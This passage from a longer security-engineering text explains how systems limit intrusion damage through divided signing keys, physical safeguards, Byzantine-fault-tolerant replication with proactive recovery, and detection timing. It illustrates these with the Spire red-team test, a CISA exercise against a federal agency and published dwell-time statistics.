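One security argument for a software update system lists each compromise it tolerates and the damage that would result, which few others do. In that system, someone who steals only the targets keys can sign a list of malicious files, but customers' computers will ignore it because no valid release list refers to it.

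In practice there are fewer barriers than the table suggests. The timestamp role has to sign so often that a computer must do it automatically, and some projects automate the release role as well. An intruder who breaks into that computer may get both keys at once. Only the targets keys then protect customers from the intruder, as Samuel and colleagues acknowledge.

Samuel and colleagues recommend a *threshold* for the targets and root roles, so that a role's signature counts only if several of its keys have signed. If a role needs any two of its three keys, and each key has an independent 5 per cent chance of being stolen in a year, the chance that at least two are stolen is about 0.7 per cent. If all three keys are on one laptop, the chance returns to 5 per cent, because a single theft takes them all. The paper warns small organisations that keys stored together are only as secure as a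 single key.

The root keys need the most protection, because a thief who has enough of them can appoint new keys for every other role. The owners then can't reliably replace the root keys without another trusted way to reach customers. The root role rarely signs anything, so its keys can stay offline, where remote intruders can't reach them. As long as the root keys are safe, the owners can use them to cancel and replace any other stolen key.

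Expiry dates limit how long a freeze attack can stay hidden. If the copies of the update server refresh once a day, the timestamp note can expire after a day or two, and an attacker with no keys can replay the old note only until then. An attacker with the timestamp key can sign new notes but can't renew the release list, so the customer's computer will detect the problem when that list expires. The customer still won't have the update, and somebody will still have to fix the problem. The limit disappears if the attacker can also set back the customer's clock. It is also very loose in the second-last row of the table, because a root file may reasonably last for several years.

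Uptane adapts this design to cars by dividing authority between two servers. One holds genuine software for the car's many small computers, and the manufacturer and its suppliers sign that software with offline keys. The other, called the director, tells each car which programs to install, and its keys have to stay online. A computer that checks both servers will reject new malicious software from an attacker who controls only the director. Here too, the attacker can still do harm through permitted actions, by ordering the car to install genuine programs that don't work together. The bound is weaker for the simplest computers, which may check only the director's signature.

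A table like the one above describes a design, and the program in the car may not follow it. In 2018, Bandur, Lawford and colleagues at McMaster University wrote an assurance case for car software updates that covered both accidents and attacks. They report in *Using Assurance Cases to Prevent Malicious Behaviour from Targeting Safety Vulnerabilities* that it helped them find a vulnerability in the implementation of Uptane, but they don't describe the flaw. Even a small omission could remove a limit on the damage. If the program didn't check expiry dates, for instance, "until the release file expires" would become "for ever", even though the signatures would all still be valid.

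Dividing the keys also doesn't protect against malicious code that enters a program before anyone signs it. Samuel and colleagues assume that a project's internal procedures for managing its software are secure. If they aren't, honest people will sign the attacker's code with every required key.

### Limits that no command can change

Bandur and colleagues came to doubt their 2018 approach, which had treated safety and security as equals, because an attacker can get around barriers that work well against accidents. In their example, a well-designed lid prevents a spill when somebody knocks over a coffee cup, but a malicious person could damage the lid beforehand in a way the drinker wouldn't notice. A safeguard can therefore be relied on to bound damage only if the attacker can't disable it. In many factories and power stations, the safeguards are networked computers, and attackers have broken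 into safety controllers before.

Idaho National Laboratory, a US government research centre, has a method for industrial plants called consequence-driven, cyber-informed engineering. The plant's managers and engineers first choose the few events that would be disastrous, such as an explosion or a year without production. They then trace all the equipment, software, people and suppliers involved in each event, and work out how an attacker could cause it. Finally, they look for a change to the plant that would make the attack fail even if the intruder controlled the computers. Where they can't find one, they rely on detecting the attack and responding to it.

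An imaginary factory has a steam boiler that is safe up to 10 bar. At full power, the burner produces 8 tonnes of steam an hour. An intruder who controls the burner, the steam outlet and every display in the control room tries to burst the boiler by closing the outlet and turning the burner up. The boiler has a relief valve that can release 10 tonnes an hour. The valve is held shut by a spring, which the intruder has no command to alter. The engineers chose the spring so that the valve is fully open before the pressure reaches 10 bar. Steam can then leave faster than the burner makes it, so the pressure stops rising.

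This argument doesn't involve software, so it doesn't depend on any claim about software flaws. It also covers commands that look legitimate. An intruder with an operator's genuine password has no more power over the valve than one who forges a message.

The relief valve deals with only one kind of harm. The intruder could instead cut off the water supply, so that the boiler runs dry and its metal overheats at normal pressure. The factory needs another device for this, perhaps a float that mechanically shuts off the fuel when the water is low. The intruder could also keep forcing the relief valve open until the managers shut the boiler down, which would stop production but not cause an explosion. Each device limits only one physical quantity, which the engineers have to identify in advance.

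The factory can also lose the bound without any attack. If the managers install a burner that makes 12 tonnes an hour, the old valve is too small. The valve may rust shut, or a maintenance worker may close the pipe to it and forget to reopen it. If somebody replaces the valve with an electronic one that engineers can adjust over the network, the intruder can attack it too.

### What would break each bound

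A single flaw in the kernel, the processor or the list of permitted channels can invalidate an isolation argument. The attacker may then reach everything at once, and may be able to do the same on every aircraft with the same computer. A proof makes a flaw in the kernel's code much less likely but doesn't reduce the damage from a flaw in the hardware. The owner therefore has to check that the proof applies to the exact processor and configuration in use, and repeat the check whenever either changes.

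Division of authority usually fails more gradually. In TUF, an attacker who steals the keys for one role after another gains power in steps, and the owners may notice in time to replace the keys. The exceptions are the root keys and any keys that one person or machine can use together. An auditor has to find out where each key is and who can use it, because a diagram of the roles won't show which keys can be used together.

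Somebody has to go to the boiler to disable its relief valve. This rules out most remote attackers but not employees, and neglect is probably a greater danger than either. The evidence that the valve will work is a recent test and a calculation that still fits the equipment. A rusted valve in one factory doesn't weaken the boilers in other factories.

Where a physical limit is available, it is the best of the three protections against permitted actions, because it restricts the effect of a command regardless of who sent it. It is much less useful for protecting secrets. If each of the web shop's 40,000 customer records takes up a kilobyte, the whole database is 40 megabytes, and an ordinary connection of 100 megabits per second can transfer it in a little over three seconds. A cable slow enough to prevent this would also be too slow for the customers, so the shop has to rely on the software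 limit in its database.

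## How many compromised servers can a replicated system survive, and for how long?

Dividing a signature among several keys stops a thief who has only one of them from signing. *Replication* protects a whole service in a similar way. Several machines, called replicas, do the same job, and the service acts only when enough of them agree, as in SRI's web server.

The number of compromised servers a replicated system can survive depends on what a compromised server can do. A component has a *Byzantine fault* if it may behave in any way, including sending contradictory messages to different neighbours. An attacker with full control of a machine can make it behave this way, so designers who plan for intrusions usually assume Byzantine faults. To survive f compromised replicas, a service normally needs 3f + 1 replicas in total.

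### Why surviving one intrusion takes four machines

Suppose the replicas control a circuit breaker by working through a numbered list of commands. The honest replicas, those that still follow their program, must all carry out the same commands in the same order, because the last command determines whether the breaker ends up open or closed. So they must agree on a single command for each number on the list.

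Three replicas are not enough to tolerate one compromised replica. If an attacker controls C in a system of replicas A, B and C, the other two can't wait for all three votes, because C may never answer. Two votes must therefore be enough. C can then tell A that command 17 is "open", tell B that it is "close", and vote for both. If messages between A and B are slow, A counts two votes for opening and B counts two for closing, so they carry out opposite commands even though both followed the rules.

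With a fourth replica, the service can require three votes for each command and still reach that number if C doesn't vote. For "open" and "close" to both pass, the four replicas would have to cast six votes, so at least two of them would have to vote for both commands. Only C will do that, so at most one command can pass.

The same counting gives the general rule. Let n be the number of replicas and q the number of votes required, called the *quorum*.

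- Any two quorums have at least 2q − n replicas in common. At least one of these must be honest, so 2q − n ≥ f + 1.
- The captured replicas may stay silent, so the others must be able to form a quorum without them, which means q ≤ n − f.

Putting the largest possible quorum, n − f, into the first condition gives 2(n − f) − n ≥ f + 1, or n ≥ 3f + 1. With exactly 3f + 1 replicas, the quorum is 2f + 1 and any two quorums share at least f + 1 replicas, more than the attacker controls.

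The extra machines are needed to agree on the order of commands. SRI's web server needed only an honest majority because its pages didn't change, so its servers had no order to agree on. Verissimo and colleagues describe a design that uses 3f + 1 machines to order commands but only 2f + 1 to carry them out, which saves money when carrying them out needs bigger machines.

*Proactive Recovery in a Byzantine-Fault-Tolerant System* (Castro and Liskov) shows how the voting works in a practical system. One replica, the primary, proposes a number for each request. The others check the proposal and vote in two rounds. If the primary seems to have failed, they replace it. The client waits for f + 1 identical replies. If at most f replicas are compromised, at least one of those replies comes from an honest replica, so the answer is correct.

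This protects the service against false answers and outages, but not against theft, because every replica holds all the data. If the owner of the web shop replaced the database with four replicas, an attacker who compromised one of them could no longer change an order, but could still copy all 40,000 customer records. The attacker would also have four machines to try instead of one.

### A threshold without a clock

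The rule n ≥ 3f + 1 doesn't account for time. If an attacker captures one replica every 30 days and nobody ever cleans them, a system of four replicas, which tolerates one intrusion, exceeds its limit on day 60. Seven replicas last until day 90 and ten until day 120. Every three extra replicas add only 30 days, while a control system for a power grid may have to run for decades.

*How to Withstand Mobile Virus Attacks* (Ostrovsky and Yung, 1991) describes an attacker who can infect only a limited fraction of the machines at any moment but can move between them, and may infect all of them over time. Later writers call this a *mobile adversary*. At the start of each round, the attacker chooses a fixed number of machines to control completely. When the attacker leaves a machine, that machine restarts with clean software from read-only memory.

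Keeping a secret from such an attacker is harder than keeping the machines running, because cleaning a machine doesn't make the attacker forget what was on it. The solution builds on *secret sharing*, which splits a secret so that no single piece reveals it. Suppose the secret is 7. The owner picks a line that crosses the vertical axis at 7, such as 7 + 3x, and gives three machines its heights at x = 1, 2 and 3, which are 10, 13 and 16. Any two of these points determine the line and therefore the secret. One point doesn't, because lines through it can cross the axis anywhere. (Real schemes use remainders after division by a prime number, so that one share gives away nothing at all.)

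An attacker who reads the first machine in January and the second in February would have two points on the line and could compute the secret. To prevent this, the machines jointly choose a random line through zero at the end of January, say 2x, and add it to the old one. The new line is 7 + 5x and the new shares are 12, 17 and 22. The secret is still 7, but the attacker's old 10 and new 17 lie on a line that crosses the vertical axis at 3. The honest machines must also erase their old shares, or the attacker could still collect two shares from the same line.

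Ostrovsky and Yung prove that a network can keep data correct and secret in this way for a very long time, even against an attacker with unlimited computing power. The proof assumes that the machines work in synchronised rounds, that each has a trusted way to restart, and that detection keeps pace with infection. They observe that if detection fell behind, the attacker would eventually control the whole network. They show that the network can tolerate some constant fraction of infected machines, but they don't give a figure for a real network.

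### Cleaning machines that look healthy

A compromised replica may behave correctly until the attacker controls enough others to act. Castro and Liskov's system therefore restores every replica on a schedule, whether or not anyone suspects a compromise, a method called *proactive recovery*. A timer on each machine interrupts whatever is running and starts a small recovery program stored in memory that a remote attacker can't alter. The replica then compares its data with that of the others and replaces anything corrupt or out of date.

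A recovering replica also needs new keys, because an attacker who had copied the old ones could otherwise go on impersonating it. The replicas in this system change their message keys frequently, for example every minute, and reject messages made with old keys. The private key that authorises each change stays inside a separate security chip, which signs messages without revealing the key.

The system can now survive any number of intrusions during its life, provided that fewer than a third of the replicas are compromised within any one *window of vulnerability*. This window is the longest time from a replica's compromise to its recovery, plus twice the longest interval between key changes. In experiments with four workstations, Castro and Liskov achieved windows of between two and ten minutes with little effect on the service's speed. These experiments did not include attacks, and a flood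 of traffic could slow a recovery and so lengthen the window. Replicas can time their recoveries and alert an administrator when one takes too long.

Recovery also requires extra machines, because a restarting replica can't vote. If one of four replicas is restarting when an attacker silences another, only two remain, and the service stops because it needs three votes. Five replicas aren't enough either. With one restarting and one silent, the remaining three would have to be a quorum, but two groups of three out of five may share only one member, which the attacker may control.

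If up to k replicas may be restarting at once, the largest possible quorum is n − f − k. Substituting this into the overlap condition gives 2(n − f − k) − n ≥ f + 1, or n ≥ 3f + 2k + 1. *Deploying Intrusion-Tolerant SCADA for the Power Grid* (Babay, Schultz and colleagues, 2019) uses this rule for Spire, a power grid control system. Spire needs six replicas to survive one intrusion while one replica restarts. Its quorum is four, and any two quorums share at least two replicas.

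If each recovery takes half an hour, six replicas recovering one at a time finish a cycle in three hours. With eight replicas, two could recover at a time, and the cycle would take two hours.

Restarts don't fix flaws, as SRI's designers conceded. An attacker whose method works again, or works on every replica, can retake the machines as fast as scheduled restarts clean them. Spire's designers therefore use a special compiler that makes random changes to how the program is arranged. Each replica gets a different version, and a new one at every recovery. This is meant to make the attacker's existing tools useless, but it does not fix flaws in the design itself.

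### An attacker who slows the clock

Proactive recovery works only if it happens on time, but designers of intrusion-tolerant systems have often preferred the *asynchronous* model, which assumes nothing about time. In this model, a message or a calculation may take arbitrarily long, and clocks may be arbitrarily wrong. Designers like it because an attacker who delays messages has no timing assumption to break.

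*Proactive Resilience through Architectural Hybridization* (Sousa, Neves and Veríssimo, 2006) reports that nobody can dependably build a system that tolerates f intrusions under this model. Neves and colleagues set out the proof in full. Suppose that by some time, perhaps five years, an attacker will always have captured f + 1 replicas. An asynchronous system has no upper limit on how long it runs, so some runs last longer than five years, and in those runs the attacker has captured more than f replicas before the system finishes its work.

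Scheduled recovery keeps setting the attacker back, but in an asynchronous system it can run late. Verissimo and colleagues point out that a replica's clock may be slow, or that an attacker who has captured the replica may slow the clock deliberately. The replica then starts its recovery late, while the attacker works on the next replica.

The theorem rules out a guarantee, but a system without one may still run for its whole life without trouble. Neves and colleagues note that asynchronous systems have handled accidental faults well for years, but an attacker can choose to strike when recovery is late. Castro and Liskov had also accepted the need for an assumption about time, calling a limit on intrusions within a window "unavoidable."

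The repair is to make only the recovery mechanism punctual. Neves and colleagues put it in a separate subsystem with its own clock, for example on a tamper-proof circuit board in each machine. The ordinary software may be as slow and as badly compromised as the attacker likes. Three quantities describe the subsystem:

- T_P is the longest time between the starts of two successive recoveries.
- T_π is the longest delay between the first machine starting a recovery round and the last one starting it.
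- T_D is the longest time the recovery takes once they have all started.

The attacker can never hold more than f replicas if T_P + T_π + T_D is less than the shortest time in which anyone could capture f + 1 of them. Suppose the attacker did hold f + 1 replicas at some moment. The subsystem cleans every captured replica within the sum of the three times, so the attacker must have captured all f + 1 within that period, which contradicts the assumption. In a six-replica system with the three-hour cycle and half-hour recoveries, each replica starting on its own, the sum is three and a half hours, so the owner has to claim that no attacker can capture two replicas in that time.

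That is a claim about prevention, and it is harder to support than it looks because the period begins with the first capture and leaves out the months an attacker may spend preparing. Someone who has already built working attacks on two replicas can use both within a minute. A fast recovery schedule helps only if recovery changes the machines enough to stop those attacks from working. The theorem also assumes that capturing more replicas takes just as long when the attacker already holds some, but in practice an attacker may learn a good deal from the first one.

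Verissimo and colleagues also describe simulations of attackers who slow the replicas' clocks. With clocks slowed by a factor of 1,000, a system with asynchronous recovery was beyond its threshold 80 per cent of the time. The system with a separate recovery subsystem was unaffected, as it had to be, because the simulated attacker had no way to reach that subsystem. The simulations show how much damage a false clock can do, but they don't show that a real circuit board would resist attack.

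The timer therefore belongs to the trusted base, along with the security chip and the clean copy of the software. Castro and Liskov found that software on the machine could reset some ordinary hardware timers, so they recommend a physical switch that blocks such changes. In *Highly Available Intrusion-Tolerant Services with Proactive-Reactive Recovery*, Sousa, Bessani and colleagues also let healthy replicas force a suspected replica to recover early. This helps against an attacker who is faster than the designers expected, provided the compromised replica does something suspicious.

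### Spire against the Sandia red team

In April 2017, a team of testers from Sandia National Laboratories attacked two control systems at another American laboratory. One was Spire, and the other was a commercial product that the organisers had set up according to NIST's recommended practices. Spire's developers credit the team with the expertise of a nation-state. Both systems managed programmable logic controllers, small industrial computers that open and close circuit breakers. In such a system, a central server collects readings from the controllers, shows them to an operator and passes on the operator's commands. Spire replaces the central server with replicas.

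The testers attacked the commercial system first, starting from the power company's office network as if they had already broken into it. A firewall separated that network from the control equipment, and nobody expected them to do any harm from there. According to Babay and colleagues, within a few hours they had got through the firewall, copied the controller's memory and taken over the controller by loading an altered configuration. When the organisers connected them directly to the control network, they also sent false information to the operator's screen and blocked the true readings.

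Spire had four replicas, enough to survive one intrusion but not to also restart a replica without risking delays. It therefore ran without automatic proactive recovery. Its developers could watch the experiment but not intervene. After a couple of hours on the office network, the testers reported that they could see nothing of Spire and asked for a direct connection. For two days they scanned for open ports, sent bursts of traffic, forged network addresses and tried to divert messages through their own machine, but none of this worked.

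Ordinary network hardening stopped the testers. No replica was compromised during those two days, so the others never had to outvote one. The developers had fixed in advance which machine could use which address, so forged announcements had no effect. They had also closed every unneeded connection, encrypted the traffic and put a small protective computer, a proxy, between the controller and the network. Babay and colleagues say that without the low-level measures, the testers would probably have managed at least to interrupt the service.

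The comparison with the commercial system has the same weakness. The two systems differed in replication, encryption, address tables and where the controller was placed. The experiment didn't test a commercial system with one central server and all of Spire's hardening, which might have survived those two days just as well.

On the third day, the testers received Spire's source code and an ordinary user's access to one replica. They first stopped the program that connected the replica to the others. The service continued, as it should after losing one machine in four, but a simple crash would have tested this equally well. They then ran a modified version of the program, which couldn't communicate because it lacked newly added encryption. They also tried two known ways of gaining full control of the machine, but both failed because its software was up to date. Finally, they altered the installed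 program itself. The other replicas accepted it as a genuine member of the network, but the flaw the testers hoped to exploit was in code that Spire had switched off.

The organisers then gave the testers full administrator control of the replica and the latest source code. This stage came closest to testing the replication claim, because the testers now had everything an attacker is assumed to have under that claim. They still couldn't disrupt the service, but they concentrated on the network software that carries messages between replicas, trying to make it treat the other machines unfairly. Babay and colleagues don't describe any sustained attempt to break the voting by sending contradictory messages, as C does in the example of the breaker. They acknowledge that the testers might have caused damage with more time.

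The experiment also provides no evidence about how long Spire would last. Replicas weren't recovered on a schedule, so the testers had no deadline for compromising them, and the testers never had to find out whether a method that worked on one replica would work on a differently compiled one. Early in 2018, the developers installed six replicas in a disused power plant that was still connected to the grid. For six days, the system controlled three real breakers without disturbing the plant, and it updated the operator's screen faster than the plant's commercial system. This is useful evidence that replication needn't make control too slow, although nobody attacked the system during the test.

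The limit on compromised replicas doesn't cover some parts of Spire. The proxy uses an old industrial protocol with little security of its own to communicate with the controller, so an attacker who compromised the proxy could presumably send the controller any command. An attacker at the operator's screen wouldn't need to compromise a replica either, because honest replicas would vote for false commands as readily as real ones.

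When so many replicas have crashed and lost their data that the others can't restore it, Spire can reset itself and get the current state from the controllers, though not the history of past readings. Power equipment has this advantage over a bank or a shop because the breakers themselves are the true record of which breakers are open.

### Outvoting a false speedometer

The same reasoning applies to sensors. *Towards Assurance Cases for Resilient Control Systems* (Weimer, Sokolsky and colleagues, 2014) presents an assurance case for part of the cruise control of the LandShark, an unmanned electric ground vehicle, as part of the DARPA programme that rebuilt the helicopter. The LandShark has three sources of speed readings, drawn from its wheels and from GPS. The assurance case claims that the error in the vehicle's speed estimate stays bounded even if an attacker makes one of these sources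 report arbitrary values.

The estimator chooses the speed that requires the fewest sensor readings to be false. Suppose every uncompromised sensor is accurate to within 0.3 kilometres an hour, and the three sensors show 9.9, 10.1 and 25. No speed fits all three readings, but 10 fits the first two, so the estimator treats the third as false.

A cleverer attacker would send a reading just close enough to be believed. The estimator may then settle on a slightly wrong speed, but with only one false sensor, the speed it chooses always fits at least two of the three readings, and at least one of those is honest. The estimate is within 0.3 of that honest reading, which is within 0.3 of the truth, so the error can't exceed 0.6. This is the overlap argument again, simplified to a single moment. A replicated server needs four machines to survive one attack, but three sensors are enough here because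 a single trusted computer receives all the readings, so a false sensor can't send different readings to different recipients.

To justify the method behind the claim, Weimer and colleagues cite a published proof and trace the equations step by step back to the vehicle's motors and wheels. For the software, they rely partly on a machine-checked proof about the code that delivers the readings, and partly on the wide use of the tool that generated the calculation. The case covers an almost straight course on dry, nearly level ground, which an owner can check before sending the vehicle out.

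Weimer and colleagues say, however, that there is no direct way to prove that at most one sensor is under attack, because this assumption describes a limit on the attacker. As indirect support, they note that a separate program handles each sensor and publishes its readings on a separate channel, which makes it harder to corrupt several sensors' readings. But they allow for an attacker who can alter messages inside the vehicle, and separate channels give little protection if one intruder can write to all of them. Two false readings of 25 would outvote the correct one, and the estimator would report 25 with no sign of trouble.

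The estimator uses readings from several successive moments and counts a sensor as attacked if any of its readings in that span is false. If an attacker corrupts one sensor and then switches to another within the span, two of the three sets of readings are spoiled, even though only one sensor was under attack at any moment. The limit on attacked sensors therefore has to cover the whole span, just as the limit on captured replicas has to cover the whole time between recoveries.

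## Will an intrusion be detected in time?

Voting among replicas and scheduled restarts protect a system even when nobody notices the intruder. The web shop has neither, and nor do most organisations. Their owners have to notice an intrusion and end it before the loss passes the damage bound, so they are claiming that

*D + R < A*

for every intrusion the argument tolerates. D is the dwell time, from the attacker's entry until someone detects the intrusion. R is the time from then until the attacker can do no more harm. A is the time from entry until the loss would pass the limit if nobody intervened. D ends only when somebody who can act knows about the intrusion, so an alert that nobody reads doesn't count.

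The shop's owner allowed seven hours for D and three for R. At 200 records an hour, A is ten hours, so there is no margin. The owner could create one by improving the alarm or by lowering the database's limit. At 100 records an hour, A would be 20 hours, which would leave ten hours to spare with the same alarm and technician. Better containment can therefore make up for slow detection, but not when the loss happens all at once. An attacker who reaches the secret key that signs a company's software can copy it in less than a second, which is too fast for any alarm to prevent.

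### Slow alarms and fast attackers

Owners often support the timing claim with averages, which can be badly misleading. The table shows intrusions at an imaginary company. The columns give the time the company takes to detect and end an intrusion, the rows give the time the attacker needs to do unacceptable damage, and the percentages are shares of all intrusions.

| | Ended after 1 hour (60%) | Ended after 6 hours (30%) | Ended after 200 hours (10%) |
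|---|---|---|---|
| Damage after 100 hours (60%) | In time | In time | Too late |
| Damage after 20 hours (20%) | In time | In time | Too late |
| Damage after 3 hours (20%) | In time | Too late | Too late |

The company's median time is one hour and the attackers' is 100 hours. The means are about 22 hours and 65 hours. The company is faster on both measures, but if the two times are independent, it is still too late in 16 per cent of intrusions, which is the sum of the four "too late" cells.

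Independence is also a generous assumption, because a skilled attacker may be both quick and hard to notice. A safer method is to choose a deadline, t, and add two chances:

P(too late) ≤ P(D + R > t) + P(A ≤ t)

This bound holds however the two times are related, because a defender who finishes by the deadline can be too late only if the damage was also done by then. With a deadline of ten hours, the company finishes late in 10 per cent of intrusions and the attacker does the damage before the deadline in 20 per cent, so the risk that the company responds too late is at most 30 per cent. The bound depends only on how often the company is slow and how often the attacker is fast, so halving the one-hour response to the easy cases would improve the company's average but leave the bound at 30 per cent.

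Even this assumes the attacker's method is random, but an attacker who knows the alarms can choose one that takes 200 hours to notice.

### What the published figures measure

Security companies publish figures for both sides of the inequality. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) gives a median dwell time of 14 days for the intrusions that the Google-owned security firm investigated in 2025, up from 11 the year before. The median was 122 days both for espionage and for cases in which North Korean IT workers had got inside companies. Cases involving BRICKSTORM, a backdoor that attackers install on network equipment, averaged 393 days.

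Attackers are much faster. CrowdStrike (2026), another security company, puts the average "breakout time" of criminal intruders in 2025 at 29 minutes, and the fastest at 27 seconds. Breakout time is the time from first entry to lateral movement onto another system. Reaching a second system matters because a design that tolerates the loss of one machine may not tolerate the loss of two. Salivio (2026) reports in *AI-fuelled cyber attacks hit in minutes, warns CrowdStrike* that data theft began within four minutes of entry in one of CrowdStrike's cases.

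Palo Alto Networks' *2026 Unit 42 Global Incident Response Report* (2026), which covers more than 750 major incidents, reports that the fastest intrusions took 72 minutes to go from entry to data theft. SecureWorld's *The Machine-Speed Mandate* (2026) adds that this figure is for the fastest quarter of intrusions and was 285 minutes a year earlier.

The 280-fold difference between 14 days and 72 minutes means little, because the figures come from different companies' cases and a theft that has begun may still be far from the owner's limit. The samples are also biased. Mandiant and Palo Alto Networks see intrusions serious enough for someone to call them in, so they miss many that victims quickly stopped themselves. They also miss undiscovered intrusions, which probably include some of the longest. Breakout time excludes intruders whom defenders stop on the first machine. All three companies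 sell detection or response services, so they have some interest in alarming figures.

A short dwell time isn't necessarily good news either. In 14 per cent of Mandiant's cases, and 44 per cent of those involving ransomware, the victim first heard of the intrusion from the attacker. A ransom note ends the dwell time, but it usually arrives after the damage. If attackers sent their demands a week earlier, the median dwell time could fall without any improvement in detection. The median may now be rising without any decline in detection, because a smaller share of extortionists encrypt their victims' files. Encryption is hard to overlook, so attackers who only steal data can stay quiet for longer. KBI.Media's *Palo Alto Networks Unit 42 Releases Global Incident Response Report 2026* (2026) reports encryption in 78 per cent of extortion cases in 2025, down from more than 90 per cent in earlier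 years.

Defenders have also lost some of the warning that minor infections used to give. Some criminal groups specialise in breaking into systems and then pass their access to a second group, which does the damage. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) reports that the median time before this hand-off fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025, because the first group now often installs the second group's tools as it breaks in. A technician who deals with minor alerts at the end of the day would once have had a fair chance of acting before the second group arrived.

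These figures cannot replace an owner's own measurements. They suggest that an owner who relies on people to respond should first make attacks slower, as the shop does with its limit on records, because an attacker on an ordinary network may need only minutes.

### A thousand false alarms for every real one

Making the detector more sensitive can shorten D, but it can also cause too many false alarms. Intrusions are so rare that almost everything a detector examines is harmless, so even a very low error rate produces mostly false alarms. The computer scientist Stefan Axelsson pointed out this problem in 1999.

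Suppose a network handles 100,000 connections a day, and an intruder is behind one in a million, or about one every ten days. A detector raises an alarm for 99 per cent of the intruder's connections and for only one in 1,000 of the innocent ones. (These figures are invented, and the detector is a good one.) Over ten days, it examines a million connections. It will probably catch the one that matters, but it will also raise about 1,000 false alarms. In symbols, if p is the share of connections that are hostile, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, then

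P(intrusion, given an alarm) = pd / (pd + (1 − p)f) ≈ 0.00000099 / 0.001 ≈ 0.1 per cent

The detector is right about 99 per cent of intrusions, yet only one alarm in 1,000 is real.

That affects the timing claim, because somebody has to examine the alarms. At 15 minutes each, the 100 daily alarms take 25 hours of work, and two analysts on eight-hour shifts can clear only 64. If they work through the alarms in order, the queue grows by 36 a day. After a month it holds about 1,080 alarms, and a new one waits 17 days, even though the detector raised it within a second. If the analysts instead examine 64 alarms at random each day and discard the rest, there is no queue, but the chance of catching the intruder's connection falls from 99 per cent to about 63 per cent. Analysts who have dismissed 999 false alarms may well dismiss a real one too.

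Raising the detection rate to 100 per cent would make almost no difference. For half the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about one in a million, the same as the rate of hostile connections. An analyst could reach that rate by acting only when two detectors agree, if each has a false-alarm rate of one in 1,000 and their errors are independent. Often the errors won't be independent, because the same harmless event, such as an administrator installing new software at midnight, may set off both detectors.

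The other remedy is to reduce innocent activity. If only a few named accounts and machines may reach a sensitive server, and they make 100 connections a day, the same detector raises one false alarm there every ten days. CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, recommends restricting access to critical servers partly for this reason. The restriction also slows the attacker, so it helps on both sides of the inequality.

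### Five months inside a federal agency

A CISA exercise showed how much a large organisation can overlook. In early 2023, CISA's testers attacked a large civilian federal agency without warning its defenders. The exercise lasted about eight months. The testers imitated hackers working for a foreign state for the first five, then helped the defenders work out what had happened. CISA published an account in 2024.

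The testers entered one part of the network through an unpatched web server and another by sending a malicious message to an employee. On a shared drive, they found a file of passwords left by a former employee. The file gave them access to several powerful accounts, including two whose passwords had not been changed for over eight years. The testers then took over the agency's whole Windows network, including its most sensitive servers, and from there broke into a partner organisation.

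The defenders still hadn't detected the testers after five months, when the testers revealed themselves. D was therefore more than five months, with no known upper limit. The intrusion was also easier to detect than many real attacks, because the testers didn't delete any logs and, once they had achieved their first aims, switched to a wider and often cruder range of methods, hoping to attract attention.

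The agency had plenty of evidence of the intrusion. Security software on its computers had caught several of the testers' tools, including the file that first let them in by email, but the defenders didn't always read its alerts daily. A fault in one tool sent 8 gigabytes of traffic out of the network in a single afternoon, and the monitoring systems didn't flag it as unusual. The defenders weren't checking which internet addresses their machines looked up, because they thought their parent organisation was doing it. A system administrator spent weeks investigating odd behaviour on the network without the security team knowing. The testers knew about the investigation and moved their software.

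The defenders could reconstruct the intrusion only by combining their logs of individual machines, traffic inside the network, traffic leaving it, and logins. They kept logs for only 60 to 90 days and kept quarantined files for 30 days. Five months after the first entry, the evidence of it could already have been gone for two months.

Palo Alto Networks describes the same pattern in real incidents. Investigators often find afterwards that the logs contained signs of the intrusion, but the victim's staff would have had to piece them together from several disconnected systems.

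During the last three months, the defenders began reviewing alerts daily, which helped them notice new attempts to move through the network. They learned to look for suspicious behaviour as well as known tools. Their early rules had been too narrow. After finding one of the testers' programs, they wrote a rule that caught several similar ones but missed all six of the other toolkits. The agency later rebuilt some groups of servers from scratch, removed more than 30 per cent of its service accounts (accounts that programs use), and began checking for servers making unexpected connections to the internet.

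CISA reports that response times improved but gives no figures. The defenders were also learning from the testers they were trying to catch. A second secret exercise, with testers they had never met, would be much better evidence that D had fallen.

### Silence as evidence

At the federal agency, the testers could also influence what the defenders saw. They changed the dates on files, and analysts who trusted those dates got the timeline of the breach wrong. The defenders recorded network traffic on machines that the testers controlled, so the testers could watch and could have altered the recordings. The testers could also read the detection rules, so they knew where to put files without setting off an alarm. Some staff discussed the investigation through accounts on the compromised network.

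Real attackers do similar things. Mandiant describes intruders who clear logs and disguise changes to files, and others who stay on network equipment that can't run ordinary detection software. A month without alerts may therefore mean that nobody has broken in, or that an intruder has avoided detection.

A month without an alarm is weaker evidence that a network is free of intruders if some intruders can avoid or disable the alarms. Suppose, with invented figures, that an owner thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that an intruder is in the network, and has alarms that would catch 90 per cent of intruders within a month. If the month passes without an alarm, the chance falls to about 0.5 per cent. If half of all intruders can avoid or disable the alarms, so that the alarms catch only 45 per cent, the chance falls only to about 2.8 per cent. If an intruder could always avoid the alarms, the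 chance would stay at 5 per cent however many months passed without one.

The absence of an alarm is more informative if the sensor is somewhere the attacker doesn't control. For example, the shop's database can count the records that the web server requests, and an attacker on the web server can't change the count. Mandiant advises sending logs to a central store immediately and raising an alarm if a machine unexpectedly stops sending them. After breaking in, the attacker can still send false entries, but can't erase what the machine recorded earlier. Owners can also periodically simulate an attack to check that the alarm still goes off.

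Each of these measures adds something to the trusted base. If the central log store uses the same administrator passwords as everything else, an attacker who steals one can erase the logs there too. A store that keeps logs for 90 days will delete its records of the start of an average BRICKSTORM intrusion about 300 days before anyone notices the intrusion.

### Monitoring inside the power grid's networks

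The US energy regulator's rules for the electricity grid assume that attackers get in. In January 2023 the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) told NERC, which writes the grid's reliability standards, to require monitoring inside the networks that control important equipment. *Critical Infrastructure Protection Reliability Standard CIP-015-1* (2025), the order that approved the first version of the new standard, restates FERC's reasons. The existing rules concentrated on stopping unauthorised access at the edge of the protected network. If a trusted supplier or employee brought in a threat, an attacker already inside could gain more powerful accounts, move between devices and run malicious programs unnoticed.

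CIP-015-1 requires grid companies to monitor traffic inside the protected network and evaluate anything unusual, keep the data about it, and protect that data against unauthorised deletion or change. FERC had asked for this protection to make it harder for attackers to remove evidence of what they had done.

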